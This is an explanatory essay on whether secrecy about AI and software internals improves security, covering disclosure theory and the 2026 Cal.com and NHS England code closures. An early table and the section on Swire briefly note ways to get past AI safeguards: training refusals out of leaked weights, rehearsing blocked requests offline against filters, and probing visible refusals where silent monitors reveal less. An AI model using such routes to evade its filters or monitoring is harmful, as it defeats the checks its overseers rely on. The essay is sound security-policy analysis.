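# Keeping AI system internals secret for security, and what it costs outside scrutiny

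## What is kept secret in an AI system, and the arguments for and against

The internals of an AI system are the parts that users do not normally see. They include the source code, the model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model, which anyone who has them can run and alter), the system prompt (the instructions a developer gives a language model before the user types anything), and the filters, thresholds and training data. Companies and public bodies keep many of these secret. One reason they give is security, since an attacker who knew how the system worked could use that knowledge against it. This secrecy also prevents external scrutiny (examination by people the developer does not employ, such as researchers, auditors, regulators, journalists and the people the system affects). Some of these people would have found faults that the developer missed.

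Military cryptographers, and later security engineers, argued about whether keeping a system's internals secret makes it more secure long before language models existed. People are debating it again. In 2026 NHS England, which runs the English health service, and the scheduling company Cal.com both made private source code that had been public.

### What developers withhold

Most internals have a use for an attacker and a use for a defender, and often it is nearly the same use.

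| Internal | How an attacker could use it | How a defender could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | Search it for an unchecked input that gives control of the server | Find the same unchecked input and send the maintainers a correction |
| Model weights | Run the model privately and train away its refusals | Look inside the model for behaviour that ordinary questions do not bring out |
| System prompt | Word a request so that it slips between the instructions | Notice an instruction that slants the answers |
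| Filters that block requests or answers | Rehearse a forbidden request offline until it gets through | Measure how often the filter blocks a nurse's harmless question about overdoses |
| Thresholds and detection rules | Keep every payment just below the sum that sets off a fraud check | Test whether the rule flags one group of people without good reason |
| Training data | Pick out personal details to coax from the model | Discover that the answers to a published test were in the data |
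| Unfixed vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker can use) | Break in before the repair arrives | Switch off the affected feature until the repair arrives |
| Results of safety tests | Learn which dangerous task the model does best | Check whether the tests support the developer's claims |

Whether to keep a given internal secret depends on how much attackers and defenders would each learn from it beyond what they could work out anyway, and on whether defenders would use what they learned. Showing that disclosure would help attackers, or that it would help defenders, does little to settle the question.

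Outsiders can also have more or less access. With black-box access, a tester sees only the system's inputs and outputs, as any customer does. With white-box access, the tester also sees the weights, the code and the model's internal signals as it runs. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, compare the long debate over transparency in computer security with the newer one in AI. They found little consensus on which kinds of access are necessary or sufficient for understanding an AI model. This makes it easier for developers to offer only the least revealing kind and describe it as transparency.

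### Keys and designs

In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs published six requirements for military ciphers. Armies had begun to send orders by telegraph, and older systems relied on bulky codebooks that an enemy could capture. One of the requirements, now known as Kerckhoffs's principle, was that a cipher must not depend on secrecy and must do no harm if it falls into enemy hands. In its modern form, the principle is that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows everything about it except the key, a small secret that can be replaced. The American mathematician Claude Shannon later restated this as a starting assumption for designers: "The enemy knows the system being used." As Hall and colleagues explain, Shannon's version links openness to proofs of security. To prove that a cipher is strong, a cryptographer must state what the attacker knows, and it is safest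 to assume the attacker knows everything but the key.

The principle permits secrets but restricts which ones a system should rely on. *Security by Obscurity*, a post from Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP, gives two reasons why keys make better secrets than designs. First, an owner can use different keys in different places and at different times, so losing one does limited damage, whereas few owners can keep changing their design. Second, the strength of a random key can be calculated. A key of 128 random bits has 2 to the power of 128 possible values, but there is no comparable way to calculate how much effort an attacker would need to guess how a system works.

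The same post gives an example where no key is available. A navy that must get a troopship across an ocean cannot encrypt the ship. It can only keep the route secret, and the protection is lost if the enemy learns the route.

AI internals differ in how easily they can be changed once they leak. A developer can rewrite a system prompt in an afternoon. An agency can move a fraud threshold, but this also changes who comes under suspicion. Source code is harder to change because patches, which remove particular vulnerabilities, leave most of the design as it was. Weights are the hardest. A developer can train a new model at great expense, but anyone who has copied the old one still has it.

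Weights also differ from a cipher's design because they are valuable in themselves, whereas the design serves to protect a message. Kerckhoffs's principle does not address this difference, so a developer can accept the principle entirely and still keep the weights secret. The principle would require the protections around the weights to hold even against a thief who knows how they work.

### One layer or the whole defence

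"Security by obscurity" means relying on attackers' ignorance of a system as its main protection. Security engineers use the phrase disparagingly, but Hall and colleagues grant that the intuition behind it is technically correct. If a developer builds a system with the best available defences and also declines to explain how it works, attackers may well have a harder time because they must first find that out. On this view, obscurity is a legitimate extra layer of protection for a soundly designed system.

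They object to relying on secrecy for two reasons. A hidden system gives its owner a false sense of safety, since a lack of reported flaws may only mean that nobody competent has looked. Secrecy also weakens designs over time by keeping away people who would have improved them. Hall and colleagues emphasize the threat model, a statement of who might attack, what they can do and what the system protects. A published threat model also states what the system does not protect, so that users know when to avoid it and researchers know which assumptions to test. Hall and colleagues find that AI developers and researchers are much more willing to define what a model will do well than to describe the failures their definitions don't cover.

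The cash-machine industry offers a good example of false confidence. Anderson's *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)* describes the special processors that banks use to protect customers' PINs. These had been around for some twenty years, but few people outside the payment industry had paid them any attention, even though some manuals were available online. Researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others soon followed with many more, and the technology became largely ineffective. A defender could argue that secrecy had provided twenty years of protection at almost no cost, but this assumes that no thief had privately found the same attacks, and a thief would have had every reason to keep quiet.

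### "Many eyes", and who has to be told

The positive case for openness is usually called "many eyes" or Linus's Law, which the programmer Eric Raymond stated as "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." The more people can inspect a system, the more likely it is that a given flaw will be obvious to one of them. Hall and colleagues point to security practices built on this idea. Companies pay "bug bounties" to outsiders who report flaws. The American standards body NIST chooses new encryption methods through public competitions, where entrants must publish a full description of their method and other specialists try to break it. Academic conferences welcome papers devoted to attacking an existing system, provided they add some insight or remedy.

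Supporters of the argument acknowledge that it has conditions. Hall and colleagues cite the cryptographer Bruce Schneier, who holds that open code improves security only if people actually study it and developers promptly fix any flaws found. Publishing the code guarantees neither. People who benefit from free software have little incentive to spend weekends reading it. Anderson's example is the code that lets GNU/Linux, a free operating system, communicate with smartcard readers. The assurance such a component offers depends on the scrutiny it gets. Volunteers mostly fix what annoys them, and they are unlikely to match what a hostile government might spend on the same few files.

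Another obstacle with AI is that people willing to look for flaws may not be allowed to. The terms of service of many prominent AI tools forbid or discourage the necessary work, according to Hall and colleagues, and some researchers have been told to cut parts of their findings. The security field had similar problems in earlier decades, including lawsuits and attacks on reputations, before its present disclosure practices took hold.

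Those habits are mostly about timing. Under full disclosure, the finder of a flaw publishes everything about it at once. Under coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the maintainer privately, allows time for a fix and then tells the public. The private period is called the embargo. In eWeek's *To Tell or Not to Tell*, Schneier defended full disclosure as "the worst we can do, except for everything else". He said that people confuse information about a vulnerability with the vulnerability itself, and that nothing improves when everyone keeps quiet. Most of the field has since settled on coordinated disclosure.

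An embargo makes sense only if attackers are slow to find the flaw on their own. The law professor Peter Swire (2001), in *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, gathered from interviews with network security experts that knowledge of a new attack often spreads surprisingly slowly. Many attackers were following other people's scripts and did not know what to do if a step failed, so there was often time to prepare a patch before announcing the problem. Since then, AI tools that write code may have narrowed the gap between these attackers and experts.

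Vendors can also waste an embargo. In *Security in Open versus Closed Systems*, Anderson recalls giving one vendor nine months' notice before publication, which it spent entirely on an internal quarrel over which department was to blame. He still favoured a fixed notice period, because vendors may do little without the threat of eventual publication.

### Anderson's symmetry argument

Openness speeds up both attackers and defenders, and the arguments so far don't show which effect is larger. Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge, proposed in 2002 that under ideal conditions the two effects are exactly equal. He based his argument on reliability growth theory, the statistics of how software fails less often as testers find and remove its flaws.

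Suppose that a program contains many flaws, and that an hour of random testing triggers each one with its own small probability ε. The chance that a flaw is still undetected after t hours is e^(−εt), so testing tends to find the flaws with a large ε first. The failure rate after t hours is the sum, over all the flaws, of each flaw's ε multiplied by its chance of having survived. For a large system, this sum is roughly K/t over a wide range of t, where K is a constant that is lower the better the code was at the start.

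The appendix of the paper shows why. In a well-tested program the number of flaws with a rate near ε is roughly proportional to 1/ε, so that the obscure ones greatly outnumber the obvious ones. Multiplying K/ε by ε leaves K, and the integral of K·e^(−εt) over all values of ε is K/t. (The formula in the main text omits the factor ε, but the appendix includes it.)

The failure rate, K/t, falls much faster than the number of flaws that remain. If testers remove flaws at a rate of K/t, every tenfold increase in total testing removes the same number of flaws, about 2.3 times K. A heavily tested system can therefore fail very rarely and still contain many flaws, each hard to find.

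Now suppose the owner hides the code, making flaws λ times harder to find. Anderson cites an estimate that λ is between 3 and 5 for mature software. λ is in effect how much harder it is to find flaws by black-box testing than by white-box testing. It could be well outside that range for AI models, because nobody can read their weights like a program. This example uses λ = 10 and K = 1 to keep the arithmetic simple, and assumes that outsiders test the system for 10,000 hours.

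If the code is open, the failure rate after 10,000 hours of testing is 1 in 10,000, and an attacker who can also read the code needs about 10,000 hours to find a way in. If the code is closed, 10,000 hours of testing by outsiders achieve only as much as 1,000 hours with the code would have, so the failure rate is ten times higher. But the attacker can't read the code either and also works ten times more slowly, so the expected effort is still 1,000 times 10, or 10,000 hours. In symbols, if K/t is the failure rate after t hours of open testing and λ is the slowdown from closing the code, slower testing raises the rate to λK/t, and the slower attack divides it by λ, which gives K/t again.

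Anderson compared his result with an economics theorem that all well-behaved auctions raise the same revenue under ideal conditions. Real auctions differ enormously, and economists value the theorem because it helps them identify which conditions to examine. Anderson's result has the same use. Its assumptions are that flaws are numerous and independent, that testers and attackers search at random, and that the owner repairs each flaw as soon as someone finds it.

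### What breaks the symmetry

The example changes a good deal once testers and attackers no longer have the same view of the code.

| Who tested, for 10,000 hours | What the attacker can see | Attacker's expected effort |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders with the code | The code | 10,000 hours |
| Outsiders without the code | No code | 10,000 hours |
| Staff with the code | No code | 100,000 hours |
| Outsiders without the code | A stolen copy of the code | 1,000 hours |
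| Staff with the code | A stolen copy of the code | 10,000 hours |

The third row is the best case for secrecy, because the company's own testers see all the internals, the attacker sees none of them, and the owner gains the full factor of ten. Any developer with a capable internal security team can make this argument, and it is valid within the model.

Anderson doubted that the advantage would last. In commercial software, dozens of paid testers work on the code for some months, and then tens of thousands of outsiders try the product without it. If outsiders add a million hours to the staff's 10,000, an attacker without the code would need about 1,100,000 hours, compared with 1,010,000 if everybody had the code from the start. Secrecy then adds only about nine per cent to the attacker's hours. But this depends on outsiders being able to test the system and reporting what they find. A scoring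 system inside a government office doesn't get this outside testing, so the staff's advantage would persist there, provided the staff are competent. Anderson thought that evaluators paid by a vendor are often much worse at finding flaws than the people who attack a product after its release.

His formula also applies to theft, though he did not discuss it. An owner who relied on outsiders' ignorance drops from 10,000 hours to 1,000 as soon as someone steals the code. An owner whose staff had tested thoroughly with access to the code drops from 100,000 to 10,000, which is where an open system would have been all along. Only the owner who relied on secrecy ends up worse off than if they had published, which quantifies the difference between obscurity as one layer of defence and obscurity as the whole defence.

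In the model, a flaw is repaired as soon as it is discovered, but in practice it often is not. Anderson reports that IBM fixed flaws in its mainframe operating systems the eighth time that customers reported them. Customers also delay installing patches, sometimes rationally, because a patch may break a working machine. At the time he was writing, most network attacks used vulnerabilities that were already public and had patches. If the owner does not repair flaws, further testing no longer lowers the failure rate, and openness helps attackers without helping defenders.

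Eric Rescorla, a security researcher whom Anderson cites, went further, arguing that if flaws are plentiful and independent, removing one barely hardens the software, while announcing it makes every unpatched machine trivial to attack. Finding, disclosing and fixing a flaw may therefore do more harm than good. This is a serious argument for secrecy, and evidence could in principle settle it. The more often attackers rediscover the flaws that defenders find, the weaker the argument becomes. Other economists of the period drew nearly the opposite lesson from slow patching and wanted either faster disclosure or heavier liability for vendors.

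Attackers have another advantage, whether or not the code is open. Suppose a system has a million flaws, each of which would take a billion hours on average to find. An attacker needs only one and will find it in about 1,000 hours. A defender who has spent a million hours searching has only about a one in a thousand chance of having found that same flaw first. Language models accept an almost unlimited variety of inputs, so this example may describe them better than it describes ordinary programs. If it does, neither hiding nor publishing the internals would protect a model very well, and the developer would do better to limit the damage a successful attack can cause.

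There was little evidence on how these effects balance. Anderson noted that Windows and GNU/Linux each had about fifty reported vulnerabilities a year. Windows had perhaps ten to twenty times as many users, so on the simple model it should have been ten to twenty times more reliable. He surmised that GNU/Linux had made up the difference through better initial code or more effective testing. But counts of reports are a poor measure of security, since they also depend on who looks for vulnerabilities and who reports them. Anderson wanted a study of code that had split into an open version and a closed one.

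### Swire's conditions

Soldiers routinely hide their defences, while programmers say that there is no security through obscurity. Swire argued that both can be right, because hiding a defence is useful to the extent that each attack resembles a first attack. That depends on how often attackers can try, how much they learn from each attempt and how easily they tell one another. His usual example is a pit with a sharpened stake at the bottom and leaves over the top, which works very well on the first trespasser but badly on the second if the first survives or has friends watching.

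Most software does badly on all of these. An attacker can probe a firewall (a barrier that screens messages entering a network) thousands of times from home, see at once whether a probe got through, and post the result for everyone. Surveillance is an exception, because a trespasser can walk past a hidden camera and learn nothing. Swire therefore thought that monitoring should stay secret in many cases where other defences need not. The distinction applies fairly directly to AI, since an attacker learns something each time a filter visibly refuses a request, but not when a monitor silently logs the request for later review.

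In his finished 2004 article, summarised in Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, Swire sorted disclosures by how much they help attackers and how much they help defenders. The open-source view is right when disclosure helps defenders a lot and attackers little, and the military view is right in the reverse case. Disclosure can also help both sides considerably, as when companies share information about current attacks, or neither, because the information is already public. He expected disclosure to benefit defenders most when a system has many third-party users, no channel reaches only the friendly ones, and nobody has the authority to make all the users install a defence.

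These conditions apply differently to different AI systems. A chatbot that runs only on its developer's servers resembles the military base, because a single owner can fix it for everyone overnight without announcing anything. It also resembles the firewall, because anyone with an account can probe it all day. An open-weight model, whose weights anyone may download, meets all three of Swire's conditions for disclosure because it has many users, the developer doesn't know who they are, and nobody can force them to update.

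Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) praised Swire's paper but called its model only semi-mathematical, because it ranks each factor as high or low without attaching numbers. The model therefore cannot settle a case like the chatbot's, where the factors point in different directions. Dave Aitel, of the security company Immunity, rejected the comparison with physical security altogether. He wrote that people know whether someone has stolen their chair but may not know whether someone has broken into their computer. Swire replied on the Full Disclosure mailing list that his theory already explained why the two kinds of security often differ. This does not fully answer Aitel, because if a theft leaves no trace, an owner can go on relying on a secret that the attackers already have. In Anderson's terms, the owner will believe the system is in the second row of the table when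 it is in the fourth.

### Security as a reason and as a cover

A company may also hide its internals to keep competitors from copying them or to avoid embarrassment, and cite security because it is a more respectable reason. Anderson describes an antitrust settlement that required Microsoft to share interface information with competitors, except for data whose disclosure might prejudice security. He remarks drily that Microsoft was then discovering that many more aspects of its systems were security-relevant than anyone had thought. He also mentions games consoles that use authentication, a genuine security technique, to protect the manufacturer's income by rejecting memory cartridges from cheaper rivals.

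According to Cybersecurity Wiki's summary, Swire's follow-up article, *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*, assesses the security and competitive motives for secrecy largely independently. Both motives can apply at once, so evidence of a commercial motive does not show that the security concern is false. A developer's model weights, for example, are highly valuable to both competitors and criminals. But each claim needs its own support. Swire had earlier argued that companies with monopoly power tend to hide more than is good for society, and that government agencies, which face no market test, have strong incentives to do the same.

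An outsider who wants to know whether a secret is kept for security or for commercial reasons can start by asking for the threat model. The owner should be able to name the attacker and the step that the secret makes harder. If a few hundred queries would reveal the same information, keeping it secret can hardly provide much protection. How long the secrecy lasts is also informative, because the security case for hiding a particular flaw weakens once the patch is installed, while a commercial reason may continue indefinitely. An outside auditor who has signed a confidentiality agreement is neither a competitor nor an attacker, so an owner who refuses the auditor too should explain why, although every additional reader adds some risk of a leak.

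## NHS England and Cal.com close their source code

In the spring of 2026, Cal.com and NHS England each withdrew public source code because they feared that attackers would use AI to search it for vulnerabilities. The code was ordinary software, such as booking pages and data standards, rather than the internals of an AI model. The two closures are the clearest recent test of the argument for secrecy because programmers can read and repair this kind of code, outsiders had access to it before it was withdrawn, and both owners gave security as the reason.

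### Cal.com's decision

On 14 April 2026 Cal.com, which makes software for booking meetings, announced that it would stop publishing its code after five years of doing so. In *Cal.com is going closed source. Here's why*, its chief executive, Bailey Pumfleet, argues that breaking into an application used to take skill and a lot of time, and that people lack the patience to find every flaw. AI tools don't have that limit, he says, and anyone can point one at a public codebase. He gives the example of a 27-year-old flaw in BSD, a free operating system with a reputation for careful security. An AI model found the flaw and produced working exploits within hours.

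Pumfleet also complains that the AI scanners companies now sell each report different vulnerabilities, so Cal.com could not establish what was secure. This may be a better argument for closing the code than his comparison of open code to the blueprints of a vault. Suppose two scanners each find twenty flaws, and only two of the flaws are the same. If both search at random, there are about two hundred flaws for them to find. Repairing everything on both lists would then leave most of the flaws for the next attacker, and Rescorla thought that finding and fixing flaws does little good in that situation. Pumfleet gives no figures for the overlap, and scanners that specialise in different kinds of flaw would also disagree, so the total may be much smaller.

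Cal.com kept some code open by releasing a version called Cal.diy under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use and change it. Pumfleet says the code Cal.com runs for its customers differs significantly from Cal.diy, with major rewrites of the parts that check who is logging in and handle data. According to a summary in daily.dev's *Cal.com Goes Close Source Because "AI Can Easily Exploit Open Source Software*, Cal.diy lacks team features, corporate single sign-on and automated workflows, and is suitable only for personal use. In FOSS Force's *AI Pushes Cal.com to Shutter Open and Go Nonfree*, a reporter who had not tried Cal.diy likened it to crippleware, but accepted that security was the real motive for the closure. Businesses tend to pay for the missing features, so the closure may also protect Cal.com's income.

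Strix, one of the scanning companies, had been privately reporting vulnerabilities to Cal.com for some weeks. Its *Open Source Isn't Dead* (2026), published the day after the announcement, praised Cal.com's engineers as responsive and withheld details of the flaws because some still had no patch. Cal.com therefore closed its code while the flaws were under embargo. Hiding code is easy to defend while known flaws await repair, but that reason no longer applies once they are patched, and Pumfleet, who hopes to return to open source "one day", did not tie the return to the patches.

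### SDLC-8

NHS England's software teams publish their work on GitHub, a site where programmers share code in repositories, usually one for each project. On 29 April 2026 the organisation sent its staff a guidance note called SDLC-8. Terence Eden's blog post *NHS Goes To War Against Open Source* includes the text. Eden used to be head of open technology at NHSX, a unit that ran digital policy for the health service, and he helped write the policies that the note reversed.

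SDLC-8 required every repository to be private by default. A team could publish only if it had an "explicit and exceptional need" and the Engineering Board formally approved. Digital Health News' *NHSE to move away from open source over AI security concerns* (2026) reported that the rule took effect on 11 May and that teams had until the end of 6 May, one week after the note went out, to declare a need for an exemption. The stated reason was that public repositories can disclose design decisions, configuration details and other context as well as code, and that AI models can now process and reason about all of this at scale. The note mentioned Mythos, meaning Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic was offering only to selected organisations for defensive work. A spokesperson told Digital Health News that NHS England was "temporarily restricting access to some" code while it assessed the effect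 of such models.

Eden objected that most of the repositories could not realistically lead to a security incident, because they held data sets, guidance, research tools, internal tools and page designs. He also recalled that NHSX had published the code of its Covid contact-tracing app as soon as the public could install it. Millions of people used the app and hostile states had reason to study it, but he reports that publishing the code caused no security incidents. Eden has a stake in the dispute, and one well-resourced app is weak evidence about hundreds of neglected repositories. Still, the example counts against a rule based on the assumption that publishing code is dangerous in itself.

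Counts of the closed repositories differ. In mid-May Eden counted nearly 200. In *Open by Default After AI*, a guest post for the Open Source Security Foundation, Kimmich and John (2026) give a range from nearly 200 to over 850 as of 17 May, depending on the source. They add that the closure was only partial. An undated page called *NHS England*, in a directory of public-sector code, lists 1,287 repositories for the organisation, of which 371 are active. NHS England spreads its repositories over several GitHub accounts, so people who counted different accounts could easily reach different totals.

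Accounts also differ on what prompted the decision. Kimmich and John write that NHS England acted after receiving reports of vulnerabilities through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's scheme for giving defenders access to Mythos. Willison (2026) gives the same explanation in *GDS weighs in on the NHS's decision to retreat from Open Source*, where he briefly summarises Eden's coverage. But Eden wrote that he did not know what discussions had taken place, and that it looked to him as though a small group had seen a report of potential vulnerabilities. The other two accounts may be based on his guess.

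The official statement and a leaked remark both describe a more general worry. Eden quotes a person he calls senior and technical as saying that the organisation was looking at "things like Mythos" and would keep code private until it had the risk under control. The change may have begun before Mythos. NHS England removed its open-source policy pages in December 2025 and called this a routine clean-up. But a reader of Eden's blog quotes an earlier Digital Health News report in which an unnamed source attributed the removal to security concerns and a belief that the organisation lacked the capacity to maintain open-source software.

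The reason for the closure determines when it should end. If NHS England had learned of particular flaws, it could hide the affected repositories, fix them and publish them again, much as in an embargo. If it acted out of a general fear of AI, the closure has no such end point, because the models will keep improving. Eden filed a Freedom of Information request for the internal discussions, which Kimmich and John still listed as pending in September.

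By late November NHS England had shown no sign of reversing the policy. Näder (2026) wrote *Public code does not stay public by itself* for the Free Software Foundation Europe, which campaigns for publicly funded code to be public. He reported on 23 November that at least 152 more repositories from four NHS-related organisations had left their previous public locations since the start of September. About a third of those organisations' repositories had gone since May. These included code for vaccination and screening, the standards that let health systems exchange data, and the analysis behind published health statistics. Outside statisticians can no longer check that analysis at its source, and flaws in it could mislead the public without giving an attacker a way in.

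### The Government Digital Service replies

On 14 May, three days after SDLC-8 took effect, the Government Digital Service, which sets digital standards across the UK government, published *AI, open code and vulnerability risk in the public sector*. The advice does not name NHS England, but it refers to recent reports of organisations closing repositories because of AI and recommends against doing so.

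The Government Digital Service accepts that source code reduces attackers' uncertainty and lets them analyse a system faster, and that AI may increase this advantage. It expects the effect to be worst where maintenance is weak and repairs are slow. It also accepts that AI is shortening the time between a flaw's discovery and its exploitation. But it disputes the size of the advantage, because attackers can already probe a running service, examine compiled programs (the machine-readable form in which software is shipped) and look for known flaws in the shared components that a system uses. It argues that publishing code does not create the main dangers, which are the flaws themselves and an owner's inability to repair them quickly.

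The Government Digital Service and NHS England disagreed about how much public source code helps attackers, but neither reported a measurement, such as how much faster attackers work with the code than without it. The Government Digital Service calls the attackers' gain modest and usually incremental, and bases its view of what drives the risk on "user research". NHS England's note said the added risk was material.

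The advice then lists reasons for staying open even if the effect is real. One is that making code private does not retrieve copies that others have already made. This was true of the health service, because a friend of Eden's had archived all of its repositories, and Eden notes that the licences allow anyone to publish them again. Hackaday's *The Code The British Government Doesn't Want You To See (Any More)* describes an archivist known as Jonty who lists and copies repositories that the British government removes. Old copies become less useful as the owner rewrites the live system, so closing the code protects the system more as time passes. Cal.com, which had rewritten its login system, stood to gain more from closing its code than an NHS team whose service had not changed in years.

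The Government Digital Service also warns that private repositories can make their owners complacent. SecurityBrief UK reports figures from the security company GitGuardian that give this warning some support. Internal repositories were about six times more likely than public ones to contain passwords or keys written directly into the code. GitGuardian's business is finding such secrets, and privacy may not have caused the carelessness, since teams may clean code only when they are about to publish it. Even in that case, the prospect of publication would have led them to check.

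A related worry is that closed code is hard to reopen. Once a team stops preparing its code for public view, details build up that it would have to remove first. Closing the code also leaves the team to find flaws alone. Other departments and suppliers could have helped, and defenders can use the same AI tools as attackers. Finally, almost any department could follow the precedent and cite AI as grounds for closing almost anything, and the government would lose code that several departments share.

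The advice allows exceptions, but a team that wants to keep code closed must write a short threat model that names the attacker, what publication would add to the attacker's abilities, and how that could realistically lead to harm. The exception must be narrow and time-limited, and someone must reapprove it periodically. Cal.com could probably have met some of these requirements. The attacker would be someone with an AI scanner, publishing the code would make the scan more productive, and the harm would be the theft of customers' booking data. The public passages of SDLC-8 describe a capability of AI models but no attacker and no path to harm. Either would be hard to identify for a repository of page designs.

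Some details should stay secret even when code is public. The Government Digital Service assumes that public repositories contain no passwords, internal network addresses, administrators' entry points or security thresholds whose publication would make an attack materially easier. A password is like the key in Kerckhoffs's principle, because its owner can replace it. The other details are less like a key, because they protect a system only while attackers don't know them.

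Before a team may even ask for an exception, it must meet a minimum standard:

- a named owner and a plan for maintaining the code
- a contact for people reporting vulnerabilities, and a process for sorting the reports
- no passwords or sensitive operational details, with automatic checks to keep them out
- evidence that the team designed the system securely
- automatic scanning, and automatic updates of shared components
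- agreed deadlines for patching serious flaws, and proof of meeting them
- for code that nobody maintains, a clear label, and either an owner for any live service that uses it or the closure of that service.

Under the advice, a team that cannot meet the standard must find the staff or retire the system, and may not keep the code private instead. This is sound as a long-term rule, but harder to apply when a health service discovers that nobody is maintaining the code behind its vaccination records. It cannot switch the service off, and new engineers will not arrive within the week. The advice does not cover the interim, when briefly closing the source code is one reasonable option.

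The Government Digital Service also cannot easily make anyone comply. Kimmich and John note that NHS England has considerable operational independence and that enforcement of the government's digital standards is inconsistent. NHS England's own service standard already called for new code to be open, but that did not prevent SDLC-8. Kimmich and John compare this with the United States, where federal agencies had to obtain signed statements from suppliers that their software met a security framework. The US government withdrew that requirement in January 2026 but kept the framework. They conclude that enforcement lasts longer when it relies on evidence a machine can check, such as an up-to-date list of a program's components, than on signed forms.

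They also argue that AI-based reasons for closing code won't hold for long, because models that anyone can download match the restricted ones within months. This seems to me only half right. If more attackers can scan public code, the reason for hiding it grows stronger. But the spread of these models does undermine the claim that the closure is temporary, since the threat won't pass.

### The case for closing

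Cal.com has a stronger case for closing its code than NHS England does. It runs its service itself, so one fix can protect all its customers, and outsiders can still test the live product and report what they find. It also depends less on volunteers to read its code than software owners did when Anderson wrote, because it can now pay to have an AI model read it.

The Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes a month-long trial in which teams from nine UK government organisations held weekly sessions to scan their own public code with AI models. They made 407 findings, some of them critical, for £13,000 in model fees, or about £32 each before staff time. A company can buy the same kind of scan for its private code. If its engineers then fix what the scan finds, the company is in the best position in Anderson's model, where testers can read the code and attackers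 cannot. If the code is public, attackers can buy the scan too, and they need only one exploitable flaw.

This argument depends on the owner scanning the code and fixing its flaws. Pumfleet's post does not say how many flaws Cal.com had fixed or how quickly. In the company's press release, *Open source is collapsing under AI-powered threats* (2026), he says that Cal.com wants to be "a scheduling company, not a cybersecurity company". Closing the code, however, leaves more of the security work to the company's own staff.

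NHS England's best argument is that making a repository private takes minutes, while reviewing it properly may take days. It had hundreds of repositories of uneven quality, and a single forgotten password in one of them might open a system that holds patients' records. Saif Abed, a cybersecurity adviser interviewed by Digital Health News, called the closure a sensible temporary step because AI models were changing the threat so rapidly. He also expected NHS England to follow it with a published threat assessment and a funded plan to deal with the threat. According to Kimmich and John, NHS England had closed the repositories without publishing a threat model. The case for a pause was reasonable in May, but it weakens each month that the closure grows and no assessment appears.

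### "5–10× easier to exploit"

Cal.com also states in its press release that open-source applications are "5–10× easier to exploit than closed". It attributes the figure to Huzaifa Ahmad, chief executive of Hex Security, and presents it as confirmation from third-party experts. It does not define "easier" or cite any data. Hex Security sells automated AI testing, so it benefits when companies worry about AI attackers.

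In a guest post on Cal.com's site, *AI Is Finding Critical Vulnerabilities Faster Than Teams Can Fix Them*, Ahmad reports that access to source code raised the detection of vulnerabilities by about 20 per cent over black-box testing on a public benchmark, the XBow validation suite. He says his company sees the same gap in real systems but gives no figure for it. The company's agents also found about 2,000 vulnerabilities at 28 companies, but he does not separate the companies with public code from the others, so these results cannot support the larger claim either.

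A gain of 20 per cent and a factor of five or ten could both be true. In Anderson's model, every tenfold increase in testing uncovers the same number of flaws. Suppose a scanner without the code has gone through five tenfold increases and found ten flaws in each, for a total of 50. If the code makes it ten times faster, it gets through one more increase in the same running time and reaches 60 flaws. That is only 20 per cent more, but the gain in speed matters more to an attacker who needs a single way in.

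But Ahmad's result does not establish such a speed-up. He does not report how long the tests ran or what they cost, and he leaves it unclear whether detection rose by a fifth of its earlier level or by 20 percentage points. A benchmark with a fixed number of flaws also limits the measurable gain, because a tool that already finds most of them without the code cannot improve much with it. The factor of 5 to 10 therefore remains a vendor's assertion. The 20 per cent increase, which a vendor measured, suggests that even without the code, AI tools find most of the flaws they would find with it. Ahmad concludes that closed source "doesn't make you safe by default" and that owners of both kinds of software need continuous testing.

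Strix, which sells the kind of testing it recommends, goes further, claiming that its AI agents can find complex flaws in a live service without seeing the code. It does not say whether it found Cal.com's flaws that way, and the code was public at the time, so the case does not show whether the claim is true.

Compiled programs are hard for people to read, which gives them some protection, but AI may be removing it. FOSS Force repeats an account by Gregory Kurtzer, the head of a Linux company, of a frontier model analysing an Apple IIe program printed in 1986 as raw machine code. According to Kurtzer, the model reconstructed the program's logic, explained what the programmer had intended and found a subtle bug. His account covers one small program and one bug, and includes no comparison with the same model reading the original source. Most of what Cal.com wants to hide runs on its servers,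 so outsiders cannot obtain even the compiled form.

### Flaws in public code

The government trial provides better evidence about code that has been public for some time. The Coordination Centre reports that the teams fixed every critical weakness and found no evidence that anyone had exploited any of the 407 findings. This is evidence against the fear that attackers quickly exploit whatever they can see, though the teams would also have found nothing if an intruder had left no trace. Openness also helped the defenders, because departments had already checked the code before publishing it and could give it to AI companies with little further review.

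The trial gives less support to the idea that open code is safer because many people can check it. Outsiders had been free to read this code, but for a long time nobody had examined it enough, and some of the findings were new to its owners. An outside researcher, Chris Nesbitt-Smith of the security company ControlPlane, found more in work that became public in November 2026. He scanned 349 public-sector codebases from 33 organisations with versions of Claude that any customer can use, and found vulnerabilities in about two-thirds of them. Infobae's *Un investigador usó IA de Anthropic para hallar más de 100 fallas* (2026) reports that more than 100 of the vulnerabilities were serious and that, in his view, a routine review would have caught many of them.

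His worst case involved the Planning Inspectorate, which handles disputes over land use in England. ITPro's *Researchers 'god-tier' flaws and leaked credentials in UK government's open source codebases* reports that the Inspectorate had left a working login in a public repository for 18 months. Anyone who noticed it could have read and altered files across the organisation. The Inspectorate said that its monitoring had detected the researcher's activity, that it fixed the problem within 20 minutes of his report, and that no data breach had occurred.

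Closing the repository would have helped with some of the flaws that came to light in 2026 and made no difference to others.

| Flaw | Where it was | Would a private repository have kept it from outsiders? |
|---|---|---|
| Planning Inspectorate login | In a public repository | Yes, if private from the start; not reliably once people could have copied it |
| Flaw in the automation behind a key government digital service, found in the trial | In a public repository where strangers could leave comments | Probably, because strangers cannot comment on a private one |
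| Administrator's key for a Scottish government data portal, found by ControlPlane | In the code that every visitor's browser downloads | No |
| Critical flaw in PHP, a free programming language | In software that a large share of websites run on | No |

The first two rows are valid arguments for secrecy, and supporters of open code tend to dismiss them by blaming poor procedure. Poor procedure was the cause, but organisations with poor procedures are also the most likely to publish a password by accident. Closing the source code would not have protected the Scottish key, however, because the portal sent it to anyone who opened the page. ControlPlane reported the exposure in June, and the portal has since closed permanently.

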